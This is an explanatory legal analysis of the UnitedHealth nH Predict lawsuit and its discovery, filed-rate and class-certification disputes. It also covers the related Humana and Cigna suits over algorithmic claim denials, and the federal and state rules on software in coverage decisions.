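In late March UnitedHealth told the court it could not meet the 30 March deadline and asked for 30 more days. Its lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records from almost nine years, and denied that the delay was due to "any inaction" (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*). They were gathering older email, records from other legal matters, training materials and files on the AI Review Board. Nearly 10,000 documents from the earlier years needed several levels of review.

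The explanation is plausible, because UnitedHealth's earlier searches had gone back only to July 2019 and Elkins had ordered documents from 2017 onward. But the plaintiffs had asked for documents from those years in May 2025, so UnitedHealth could have started collecting them much sooner.

The plaintiffs accepted the delay on condition that they got 45 more days for their own expert reports on class certification, which were then due on 15 May. Elkins moved UnitedHealth's deadline to 29 April without comment.

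UnitedHealth then needed more time for four of the requests. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave the company until 6 May to name the staff behind 300 patients' coverage notices and to produce the documents on government investigations, and until 20 May to produce the records on employee discipline. UnitedHealth had warned before the March order that personnel files would be slow to collect. Hilton reported that the company had also described one request, apparently the one about the 300 patients, as particularly complex.

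### What is public about the documents

Very little of what UnitedHealth handed over is public. According to Hilton, UnitedHealth reported around the end of March that its lawyers had reviewed more than 40,000 documents and that it had handed over about 60,000 pages. If those are totals for the whole lawsuit, the order had not yet added much, because by late January UnitedHealth had already handed over about 55,000 pages and its lawyers had nearly 38,000 documents to review.

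Neither side has said publicly that UnitedHealth finished by 20 May. In the next briefs, filed in August, the plaintiffs complained about UnitedHealth's response to newer requests but did not accuse it of disobeying the March order, which is weak evidence that it had complied.

Parties normally exchange documents in discovery without filing them with the court, and the protective order covers UnitedHealth's confidential material. Georgetown Law lists a joint motion of 25 February on keeping papers sealed, which predates the discovery order and probably concerned exhibits from the discovery dispute. The public may first see much of the new evidence when the plaintiffs move for class certification, although either side can ask to seal exhibits then too.

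### The request for UnitedHealth's Medicare bids

On 24 March, before UnitedHealth had finished responding to the first set of requests, the plaintiffs served three more requests. They asked for every Medicare Advantage bid the company had submitted since the 2017 plan year, the documents and data behind the post-acute care sections of those bids, and anything UnitedHealth had told Medicare about naviHealth or nH Predict outside a government investigation.

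UnitedHealth objected on 23 April and offered no documents on the bids. The lawyers discussed the requests by phone a week later. According to a letter from Michelle Grant, a lawyer for UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs said their experts needed the bids to see how expected use of care changed after naviHealth arrived. She also quoted them as saying "we think UHC is defrauding CMS and consumers". The letter is an exhibit to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026).

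As UnitedHealth understood the theory, it had overstated to Medicare how much care its members would receive, and so won approval for rates that were too high. The company denies making any misstatement. In their August brief, the plaintiffs neither repeated nor disputed Grant's quotation, and described the bids more neutrally as the source of the inputs that determine a plan's price.

### How an inflated bid could cost members money

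An insurer's bid is its estimate of the monthly cost of covering a member. If the bid is below the local benchmark, part of the difference goes to members as extra benefits or lower charges.

Suppose the benchmark is $1,200 and the insurer receives 65 percent of the difference. It expects a program like nH Predict to shorten nursing facility stays, which would lower its costs to $980 per member, but it submits a bid of $1,000 as if stays would not change. Leaving out Medicare's adjustments for members' health, the monthly amounts would be:

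| | Accurate bid | Inflated bid |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | $980 | $1,000 |
| Difference from the $1,200 benchmark | $220 | $200 |
| Insurer's share, for members' benefits | $143 | $130 |
| Medicare's total payment | $1,123 | $1,130 |

The insurer gets $20 more for basic coverage. Medicare pays $7 of that, and members lose the other $13 through reduced extra benefits or higher charges, which can affect even those who pay no premium.

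If the accurate bid were $1,210 and the inflated one $1,230, both would exceed the benchmark, and members would pay the excess as a premium of $30 instead of $10. This is the simplest kind of overpayment to prove, but UnitedHealth Group points out that many of its members pay no premium.

Even if UnitedHealth's bids overestimated nursing facility care, that would not show that it misled Medicare. Insurers rely partly on past data, so their estimates can lag when patients' use of care is falling. They also submit bids in June for the following year, so UnitedHealth's 2020 bids were due a few weeks before naviHealth began managing its members' care, and before anyone could have predicted the pandemic. The plaintiffs would need internal forecasts showing that UnitedHealth expected shorter stays than it told Medicare to expect.

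### The filed-rate doctrine

UnitedHealth answers the bid theory with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars customers from suing to challenge a rate that a regulator has approved. In *Crumley v. Time Warner Cable* (2009), the Eighth Circuit said that customers cannot recover the difference between the approved rate and the rate a regulator might have approved if the company had behaved properly. The doctrine can apply even if the company obtained the rate by fraud.

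The reason is that awarding such damages would in effect set a different rate. To award a member the $13 a month in the example, a judge or jury would have to decide that Medicare should have approved a bid of $980. Customers who sued would also end up paying less than those who did not, although regulators are supposed to ensure that a company treats its customers alike.

UnitedHealth Group says Medicare's role fits the doctrine because a federal statute requires the agency to review each plan's rates and approve or disapprove them. It also argues that an approved rate includes the service that goes with it. In *Davis v. Cornwell* (1924), for example, the Supreme Court rejected a claim over when a railroad had supplied cars to a shipper.

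The plaintiffs argue that their case is about a service UnitedHealth promised but did not deliver. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Morbey, 2026) cites *Harvey v. Centene* (2018), in which a federal court in Washington State let health plan members seek damages for missing coverage. Those members accepted that the approved premiums were reasonable for the coverage the insurer had promised.

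Morbey also cites Tunheim's own 2023 ruling in *Taqueria El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*. Tunheim declined to apply the doctrine to an insurer's practices because the insurer had not disclosed them to the regulator. If UnitedHealth never told Medicare how it used nH Predict, the plaintiffs can argue that Medicare did not approve that use when it approved the bids. Their request for UnitedHealth's disclosures to Medicare is therefore useful even if no bid was inflated.

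The doctrine threatens the bid theory much more than the plaintiffs' older theory of damages, which holds that members paid for a plan in which physicians made the decisions and received a less valuable one. Under that theory, a court could assume that the rate was fair for the plan UnitedHealth described and ask how much less the actual plan was worth. But arguing that Medicare would have approved a lower rate requires the comparison that *Crumley* forbids. In their August brief, the plaintiffs emphasized the missing service, which is the safer argument.

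UnitedHealth could also try to use the doctrine against the older theory, by arguing that Medicare approved the plan's terms and price together, so a court cannot put a separate value on one term. Morbey acknowledges that the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Firstcom v. Qwest* (2009) may extend the doctrine to promised services if awarding damages would effectively change the approved rate.

UnitedHealth has two other objections to the bid theory that do not depend on the filed-rate defense. Grant wrote that the plaintiffs seemed to want UnitedHealth to give up money it had gained, which contract damages do not normally cover. She also argued that federal rules govern the bids and that the theory therefore raises the same preemption problem that led Tunheim to dismiss most of the case.

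### Whether UnitedHealth raised the defense too late

On 10 August UnitedHealth asked Elkins for permission to add the filed-rate doctrine to the defenses listed in its answer. The deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier, so the company had to show "good cause", which depends mainly on whether it had acted diligently.

UnitedHealth Group said it learned of the bid theory only on the call of 30 April. It told the plaintiffs about the defense two weeks later and then tried to get their consent. It also said it did not think it needed to amend its answer to use the doctrine and was asking only "out of an abundance of caution".

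The plaintiffs replied that they had been claiming overpayment since their first complaint, in November 2023. They had told UnitedHealth in July 2024, and again in September 2025, that they might measure damages by the "price premium" members had paid. They also relied on Tunheim's 2022 ruling in *Taqueria*, in which he refused to let an insurer add the same defense because previous disclosures had given it enough warning.

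These disclosures only partly support the plaintiffs. A company that reads "price premium" might reasonably expect a dispute about the value of its plans, not about what it told Medicare in its bids. The plaintiffs' request of 24 March was a much clearer warning, but UnitedHealth identified the defense within eight weeks, whereas the insurer in *Taqueria* waited until after discovery had closed and the experts had served their reports.

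The delay from May to August is harder to defend, since UnitedHealth needed no more information by then. According to Morbey, the company would not respond to the requests for the bids until the plaintiffs accepted the new defense. They refused to accept it "as the price of receiving a deficient production". UnitedHealth described the talks as an attempt to settle several disputes together, and said it had agreed to produce some of the bid documents.

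The plaintiffs also said a late defense would harm them. Their expert reports were due on 14 September, and they would need evidence on what Medicare had reviewed and approved. But they had already asked for some of that evidence in March, when they requested UnitedHealth's disclosures about naviHealth and nH Predict.

UnitedHealth said there was plenty of time, though it exaggerated how much. Its brief put the end of fact discovery nine months away and the trial more than 18 months away, but under the schedule then in force they were seven months and just under 16 months away. Still, nobody had taken a deposition, and the experts had not served any reports.

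### The ruling of 1 September

Elkins granted UnitedHealth's motion after a 41-minute hearing on 1 September and gave the company seven days to file its new answer (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). She also moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to 14 October, which partly addressed their complaint about timing, and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines by 14 September.

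The minutes contain no reasons for the ruling and note that no written order would follow. The ruling lets UnitedHealth argue the defense but does not decide whether the doctrine applies to Medicare Advantage bids or blocks any of the plaintiffs' damages. UnitedHealth needed only a defense that was not plainly hopeless to get permission to amend. Tunheim would ordinarily decide whether the defense succeeds, perhaps when he rules on class certification or summary judgment.

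### The schedule and the witnesses

The dates below come from the schedule Elkins signed on 21 May (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026) and include the change she made in September.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' expert reports on class certification | 14 October 2026 |
| UnitedHealth's expert reports in response | 10 December 2026 |
| Plaintiffs' motion for class certification | 31 December 2026 |
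| UnitedHealth's opposition | 4 March 2027 |
| End of fact discovery | 11 March 2027 |
| Plaintiffs' reply | 5 April 2027 |
| Motions for summary judgment | 29 July 2027 |
| Case ready for trial | About 6 December 2027 |

The schedule that followed the joint proposal is unclear, so the dates after October may have changed. The September ruling cut UnitedHealth's time to respond to the plaintiffs' experts from about twelve weeks to eight, which gave the company a reason to ask for more time. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a ruling on the class or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

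There had been no depositions by 10 August, so no naviHealth employee had yet answered the lawyers' questions under oath about using the forecasts. In written answers from September 2025, which Morbey attached to the August brief, the plaintiffs named three former naviHealth employees as sources for their allegations: medical director Monica Finocchiaro and two care coordinators. They also said their lawyers had consulted more than 150 people who reported experiences like the plaintiffs'.

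A former medical director could be especially valuable, because most of the employee accounts STAT published concerned coordinators. But the plaintiffs did not say in their answers what Finocchiaro told the lawyers or which source supports the "90% error rate". They listed the same sources for that figure as for several other allegations.

The 90 percent figure spread again in late September, in social media posts that presented the lawsuit as breaking news. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, corrected the posts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* and explained that the figure refers to denials that patients challenged. But he also stated as fact that an algorithm had decided when Gene Lokken's rehabilitation should end, which Lokken's estate has yet to prove.

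### What the plaintiffs must prove to represent a class

To represent other patients, the plaintiffs must satisfy Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure with evidence, not just allegations. They have to show that:

- the group is too large for its members to sue together individually
- its members' claims share important questions of law or fact
- the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the group's
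- the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect the group's interests

Because the plaintiffs want damages, they must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than separate lawsuits. Courts expect a reliable way to identify the class members as well.

Class size should be the easiest requirement to meet, because UnitedHealth covers so many Medicare Advantage members. The plaintiffs' best shared question is whether UnitedHealth made its staff treat nH Predict's forecasts as limits. If it did so through a single company-wide instruction, the same evidence would help every member. UnitedHealth can answer that a court would have to examine each denial separately to learn what the physician read and why coverage ended.

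Identifying the members could be harder. On 18 March 2026, nine days after Elkins's order, another judge in the same court refused to certify a class against UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers health claims. The patients suing UMR said it had not fully covered care to prevent HIV. Their expert used claims data to infer why patients received certain tests, which the judge found too unreliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026).

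The *Lokken* plaintiffs have a similar problem. Their proposed class is limited to people who lost benefits because of nH Predict. UnitedHealth's records can show who received a notice ending coverage and probably who had an nH Predict report, but not whether the program caused the loss. The plaintiffs could ask to represent everyone who had both a report and a notice, which would make the members easy to find. But that group would include patients whose physicians never looked at a forecast, and UnitedHealth would argue that those patients have no claim.

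The named plaintiffs also differ. UnitedHealth refused in advance to cover Hull's stay, but it ended coverage for most of the others after they were admitted. The eight lived in five states, and contract law varies between states, particularly on the implied duty of good faith. Tunheim could deal with some of these differences by dividing the class into smaller groups.

The dispute over damages matters here because a price-based formula could apply to every member. Without one, the court might have to decide how many more days of care each patient needed. That is an individual medical question and the one most exposed to the preemption argument. In their September 2025 answers, the plaintiffs put overpayment first and compensation for individual harm second. If the filed-rate doctrine rules out overpayment, they lose the method best suited to a class.

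The price formula is also vulnerable under *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), in which the Supreme Court required a class's measure of damages to match its theory of what the defendant did wrong. An inflated bid is a different wrong from letting software make coverage decisions, and it would affect every member of a plan, including those who never needed a nursing facility. A formula based on the value of decisions by physicians would match better, but an expert would have to find a credible way to price those decisions.

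The amounts also differ greatly. In the bid example, a member loses $13 a month, or $156 a year, while Lokken's family paid at least $12,000 a month for his care. Small individual losses could add up to a large class award, but that award would do little for the families with the biggest bills.

If Tunheim refuses to certify a class, the eight plaintiffs can continue with their own claims, and other patients would have to sue separately. The losing side can immediately ask the Eighth Circuit to review the decision, though the court can decline.

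## Other lawsuits and the rules on AI in coverage decisions

Elkins's discovery order binds only the parties in *Lokken*. Other judges, including her colleagues in Minnesota, may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court noted that a federal district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a later case. As of early December 2026, no publicly known decision relies on the order.

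The order will help plaintiffs most in cases with similar claims. Elkins found documents about nH Predict relevant because UnitedHealth had told its members that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. An insurer that never told its members this could argue that its software is irrelevant to a contract claim. But every federal court applies the same discovery rule, and Elkins's refusal to let UnitedHealth avoid a question by denying its premise did not depend on Medicare.

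### How lawyers have read the order

*Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (National Law Review, 2026), written for policyholders by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, applies the order to every type of insurance. It recommends that policyholders routinely ask for an insurer's AI policies, oversight records and chat files. In a dispute over a damaged building, for example, the owner could ask whether software had replaced the claims adjuster's judgment.

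That extension is plausible because a building owner can often sue for bad faith. Such a suit turns on whether the insurer handled the claim reasonably, and the software's part in the decision is clearly relevant to that. The *Lokken* plaintiffs lost their bad-faith claims to federal preemption and had to tie their discovery requests to a contract.

Hunton's summary of the order is less reliable. It lists the requests about the purchase of naviHealth and about staff incentives as denied, although Elkins granted parts of both. It also omits that UnitedHealth must produce its coordinators' evaluations.

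ArentFox Schiff, writing for hospitals and other providers, describes those rulings correctly. It suggests that providers challenging denials make the same kind of before-and-after comparison as the plaintiffs, using their own records of an insurer's decisions. The firm also calls the case a "canary in the coal mine" for disputes over newer AI systems.

*Insurer Lessons From 1st Wave Of GenAI Coverage Rulings* (Polster and Lentini, 2026), written from the insurers' side, describes what UnitedHealth must produce as "significant discovery". The title groups the order with rulings on generative AI, although nH Predict does not generate text. At least one practical lesson for insurers from the order is that UnitedHealth did best where it had sworn evidence, as with the facilities where it says it never used the program.

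Hunton calls *Lokken* the second recent federal decision to allow discovery into the use of AI. The first, *United States v. Heppner*, concerned whether a person's chats with an AI program were privileged. Two other lawsuits against insurers are closer comparisons. The law firms Clarkson and Lockridge Grindal Nauen represent the plaintiffs in all three insurance cases, so the similar wording of the complaints is not independent evidence that the allegations are true.

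### The Humana suit over nH Predict

Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood sued Humana in Kentucky on 12 December 2023, four weeks after the first *Lokken* complaint. Three more plaintiffs joined in April 2024, and Barrows's estate has since replaced her as a plaintiff. Humana had also hired naviHealth to review post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage members. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth made its nurses and physicians follow nH Predict's forecasts, and they repeat the claim that patients overturn more than 90 percent of denials.

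Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" in Abate and Boelter's *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions. Humana says that physicians made each decision to deny care individually, based solely on Medicare's criteria, and that naviHealth never used nH Predict for at least one of the named plaintiffs.

In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let four of the eight claims proceed: breach of contract, breach of the implied covenant of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. Her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) treats Tunheim's *Lokken* ruling as "the most persuasive authority" on preemption. She quoted and adopted his reasoning on the two contract claims. The plaintiffs had already conceded that federal law preempted three of their other claims, and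 she dismissed the remaining claim, which was brought under a North Carolina statute.

Jennings went further than Tunheim on unjust enrichment because the plaintiffs had framed the claim differently. The *Lokken* plaintiffs based theirs on payments UnitedHealth owed for care, so a court would have had to decide what Medicare covers. The Humana plaintiffs based theirs on premiums paid for individual review that they say they never received. (One sentence in the opinion says that federal law displaces this claim, but the reasoning and the final order say the opposite.)

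The fraud claim is that Humana failed to tell people about the algorithm before they bought a plan. Humana argued that any duty to tell them would come from the Medicare Act, which would make the claim a federal matter. Jennings answered that she would have to decide only whether Humana had misled members in its own contract. That does not fully answer Humana's objection, because failing to disclose something is fraud only if some law required the company to disclose it.

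The two judges also disagreed about whether patients must finish Medicare's appeals before suing. Tunheim found that all the claims before him were closely tied to benefit decisions. Jennings found that only one of the five claims she considered was, because the others sought the value of a promised process rather than payment for care. The proposed class for the contract claims even includes members who never asked for such payment.

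Both judges still excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals. One Humana plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says the company refused her the same care seven times in a month, even though she kept winning her appeals, and five more times after another hospital stay. If that is true, it would support Jennings's view that further appeals were futile.

This part of her ruling could be vulnerable on appeal. She quoted a Sixth Circuit decision that limits such exceptions to cases where a patient would otherwise get "no review at all". That court's rulings bind her, but she then applied an older three-part test without reconciling the two. Her finding of futility might satisfy the stricter rule, but she did not say so.

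The contract claim may also be weaker than the one against UnitedHealth. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) quotes a promise to work with members' doctors to help them "get the most appropriate care". A court could hardly enforce that promise without deciding what care was appropriate, which would bring Medicare's rules back into the case. The plaintiffs say Humana's contracts also require physicians to make decisions on medical necessity, but Jennings did not quote such a term.

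Discovery in the Humana case has gone more smoothly than in *Lokken*. According to a March 2026 order, the two sides said they had been "working well with each other". By 1 July, Humana had produced 14 sets of documents, including nearly all the emails it had agreed to hand over, according to Morbey and Lehman's *Joint Status Report* (2026). Three former naviHealth employees had also produced documents, including Monica Finocchiaro, the former medical director whom the *Lokken* plaintiffs named as a source.

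Discovery topics in the Humana case include nH Predict's results for members of the proposed class, although neither side conceded that any topic was relevant. Those results could help show whether coverage tended to end near the forecast date. Elkins's order does not clearly give the *Lokken* plaintiffs the same information.

Magistrate Judge Colin Lindsay's July 2026 scheduling order gave the Humana plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to file their motion to represent a class, and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. The *Lokken* plaintiffs' motion is not due until 31 December, so Jennings may be the first judge to decide whether patients can sue over nH Predict as a group. The Humana plaintiffs also agreed to let the company add a defense, which the order does not name. In *Lokken*, the two sides spent August fighting over a similar request.

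### The Cigna suit over batch denials

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, concerns a simpler program called PxDx, which compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that do not meet preset criteria. According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files.

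The plaintiffs took their central figures from ProPublica's reporting. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each had taken five minutes.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company had earlier argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The main dispute is whether a doctor decided the claims, and that depends little on whether a program that sorts claims by preset rules counts as an algorithm.

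Cigna's plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in March 2025 in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm make the decision merely because a medical director "pushes the button".

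Of the three judges, Drozd has come closest to saying what it means for a physician to "make" a decision. The *Lokken* plaintiffs can cite him against the argument that a physician's signature is enough. But he was taking the allegations before him as true, and 1.2 seconds is extreme. His reasoning would not settle a case in which a physician spent ten minutes on a file and then agreed with a forecast.

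Only some of the six plaintiffs could benefit from the ruling. Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that no such letter existed for three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that those three could not sue over PxDx.

| Claim | Outcome in March 2025 |
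|---|---|
| Denial of benefits owed under the plan | Dismissed for all six, because they had not identified plan terms that covered their care |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run the plan in members' interests | Survived for Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Survived for Dababneh and Abbas; Rentsch had sued too late |

The *Lokken* plaintiffs could face a similar problem. They have not publicly identified an nH Predict forecast for any of the eight. If UnitedHealth's records show that nobody ran the program for one of them, the company could argue that this person has no claim, even if the denial was wrong.

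By August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, as Morbey and Nicholson (2026) report in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, compared with about 60,000 from UnitedHealth as of late March. Page counts don't measure quality, but the Cigna case was also further along in depositions. Lawyers began questioning Cigna's witnesses under oath in April, in sessions shared with a parallel lawsuit in Connecticut, while nobody had given a deposition in *Lokken* by 10 August. In the Cigna case, the two sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' class certification brief, and the trial date is 30 November 2027.

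### Employer plans and Medicare plans

The Cigna plaintiffs had insurance through employers, so their case falls under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, or ERISA, instead of the Medicare Act. Both laws override state law, but with different exceptions.

ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, except those that regulate insurance. To fit the exception, a state law must be aimed at insurers and substantially affect how insurer and customer share risk. Drozd found that a California statute on who may deny care meets both conditions. The statute applies specifically to health plans and prevents Californians from accepting a lower premium in return for letting someone other than a clinician decide what is medically necessary.

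The Medicare Act overrides state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency. A rule on who reviews claims is neither, which is why Tunheim dismissed the *Lokken* plaintiffs' claim under California's unfair competition law while Drozd let a claim under the same law proceed. Californians insured through work can therefore rely on a state statute that probably does not protect those in Medicare Advantage.

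ERISA gives members a federal claim when their plan's terms are violated, so the Cigna plaintiffs do not need state contract law. Judge Drozd found that they can at least seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims. The Medicare Advantage plaintiffs depend on state contract law to enforce a similar promise, and their insurers still argue that federal law displaces it.

| | *Lokken* | Humana | Cigna |
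|---|---|---|---|
| Program | nH Predict | nH Predict | PxDx |
| Type of plan | Medicare Advantage | Medicare Advantage | Employer |
| Surviving claims | Contract, implied covenant | Contract, implied covenant, unjust enrichment, fraud | Fiduciary duty, California unfair competition |
| Class certification motion due | 31 December 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 (proposed) |

Under Tunheim's and Jennings's rulings, patients in Medicare Advantage can sue over their insurer's promise that physicians will decide coverage. UnitedHealth could try to remove that promise from future plans, within the limits CMS sets on the Evidence of Coverage. New members would then lose the basis for this kind of lawsuit and would have to rely on CMS to enforce its own rules.

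### What Medicare allows an algorithm to do

CMS published its main rule on the subject in April 2023, at 88 Fed. Reg. 22120, and applied it to coverage from 1 January 2024. The regulation lists what a plan must consider when deciding whether care is medically necessary, including Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. It does not mention AI, but in its commentary on the rule, CMS said plans must look at the specific person and not use "an algorithm or software that doesn't account for an individual's circumstances".

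Under a separate regulation, the health professional who reviews a denial must have expertise suited to the care in question.

In February 2024, CMS sent insurers a set of answers explaining how these rules apply to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay in post-acute care, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" the care. The plan must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer meet Medicare's criteria. CMS had told STAT much the same in 2023.

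Under the guidance, the coordinator for Ruth, the invented patient with the broken hip, could use a 17-day forecast to plan a review. But a medical director could not end her coverage just because day 17 had arrived. Someone would have to establish that she no longer needed daily skilled care in a facility.

The 2023 rule came too late for many of the people in *Lokken*, including Gene Lokken, who lost his coverage in July 2022. The requirement that a health professional review denials is older and already applied to UnitedHealth at that time.

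In November 2024 CMS proposed going further by requiring plans to provide care equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. It left that proposal out of its April 2025 final rule but said it might return to the subject. In January 2026 the agency began its own trial of AI in traditional Medicare, called WISeR, in six states. Private companies use software to help review requests for certain services, but only a clinician can refuse a request.

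Patients cannot easily enforce these rules themselves. They can appeal a denial, while CMS can audit and penalize the plan. Humana argued that CMS's powers over misleading plan documents barred the lawsuit. Jennings replied that, on the plaintiffs' account, no patient would finish the appeals, so CMS would never review Humana's conduct. Her answer is incomplete because CMS can investigate a plan without waiting for an appeal, though it may or may not do so often enough to deter insurers.

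### State laws on human review

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It amended the same statute that the Cigna plaintiffs rely on. Under the older text, "no individual" other than a qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary, so insurers could argue that software is not an individual. SB 1120 explicitly forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

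The law also regulates uses of software that stop short of denying a claim. A program must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and it may not base its determination "solely on a group dataset". Insurers must periodically review its performance and let state regulators inspect it. A program like nH Predict might satisfy the rule on group data because it uses some facts about the patient, although it makes its forecast by comparing those facts with other people's records.

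At least four states passed related laws in 2025:

| State and law | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director must personally review denials for medical necessity and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Software may not deny care or replace a health care provider's role, and insurers must report whether they used it in denials |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial |
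| Texas, SB 815 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" |

These laws probably do not bind Medicare Advantage plans, because federal regulations already cover who must review a denial and what the plan must consider. Tunheim and Jennings both dismissed claims under state statutes for that reason. The laws also do not protect many people with employer coverage. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, and ERISA exempts these "self-funded" plans from state insurance law.

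The state laws may still affect Medicare patients indirectly. An insurer that has to document a physician's review for its other customers in California or Texas may find it simpler to use one process everywhere. But the state laws don't require it to use that process for Medicare Advantage.

### When a physician signs the decision

Most of these rules focus on the moment of denial and require a qualified person to make the decision. They leave open how much a program may influence that person. Suppose that Ruth's coverage ends in one of these ways:

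- A medical director reads her whole file, decides that she can go home, and then finds that the forecast agrees.
- A medical director sees the forecast first, spends four minutes on the file, and agrees with it.
- A medical director never sees the forecast, but gets the case only because a coordinator was trying to meet a length-of-stay target.

UnitedHealth could describe all three as a physician's decision. Under CMS's guidance, each could be lawful if the physician had up-to-date information about Ruth and found that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The Texas wording is stricter and might forbid the second, but only if showing a physician a forecast counts as using software to "partly" make a denial. The third would be the hardest to challenge under any of these laws, because the program affected only which cases the physician saw, not what the physician read.

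An insurer can easily comply on paper with a ban on relying "solely" on software. A physician can add a sentence about the patient's condition to a denial that was effectively decided by the software's forecast. The rules set no minimum review time, and a minimum would be crude because some files take two minutes to review and others take an hour.

If physicians agreed with the software in 98 percent of cases, that could mean that the program is good or that nobody checks it. A better test, which regulators could require, would be to hide the forecast from physicians in a random sample of cases. If they ended coverage at about the same rate and point in the stay as colleagues who could see the forecast, it probably has little effect on physicians' decisions. The test would not detect pressure on the coordinators who choose the cases.

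### The arguments for and against these tools

Insurers have a reasonable case for using software. It can approve a straightforward request in seconds, which leaves clinicians more time for difficult ones. It applies the same criteria to every file, whereas two human reviewers may disagree. Forecasting when a patient will leave can also help the family arrange a wheelchair or a visiting nurse in time. In June 2025, dozens of insurers pledged to answer at least 80 percent of fully documented electronic requests in real time by 2027, with medical professionals still reviewing any refusals on clinical grounds.

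Physicians who review claims without software also make mistakes, and they can face the same financial pressure. A law that removed the program but kept the targets for length of stay might change very little for patients.

Critics' best argument is that very fast reviews make it profitable to deny small claims. If a physician's time costs an insurer $200 an hour, a ten-minute review costs about $33, which is more than the insurer would save by denying a $30 claim. A 1.2-second review costs about 7 cents, so denying thousands of these claims becomes worthwhile. The Cigna plaintiffs make a similar allegation when they say PxDx let the company deny claims it had previously paid. Appealing takes patients as much time and effort as before, and few will spend an afternoon contesting a $30 bill.

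Insurers can answer that cheap reviews also catch bills they should not pay, and that paying those bills would raise premiums. That is true if the denials are correct, but the only way to find out is to recheck a random sample of them.

nH Predict is used for nursing facility stays, which cost thousands of dollars, so an insurer could pay a physician to review a case carefully and still save money if the patient left a few days early. The cost of physicians' time is therefore little excuse for UnitedHealth to hurry its reviews. A patient who wrongly loses coverage may also have to leave the facility before anyone corrects the mistake, whereas most of the people in the Cigna case had already been treated and were left with a bill.
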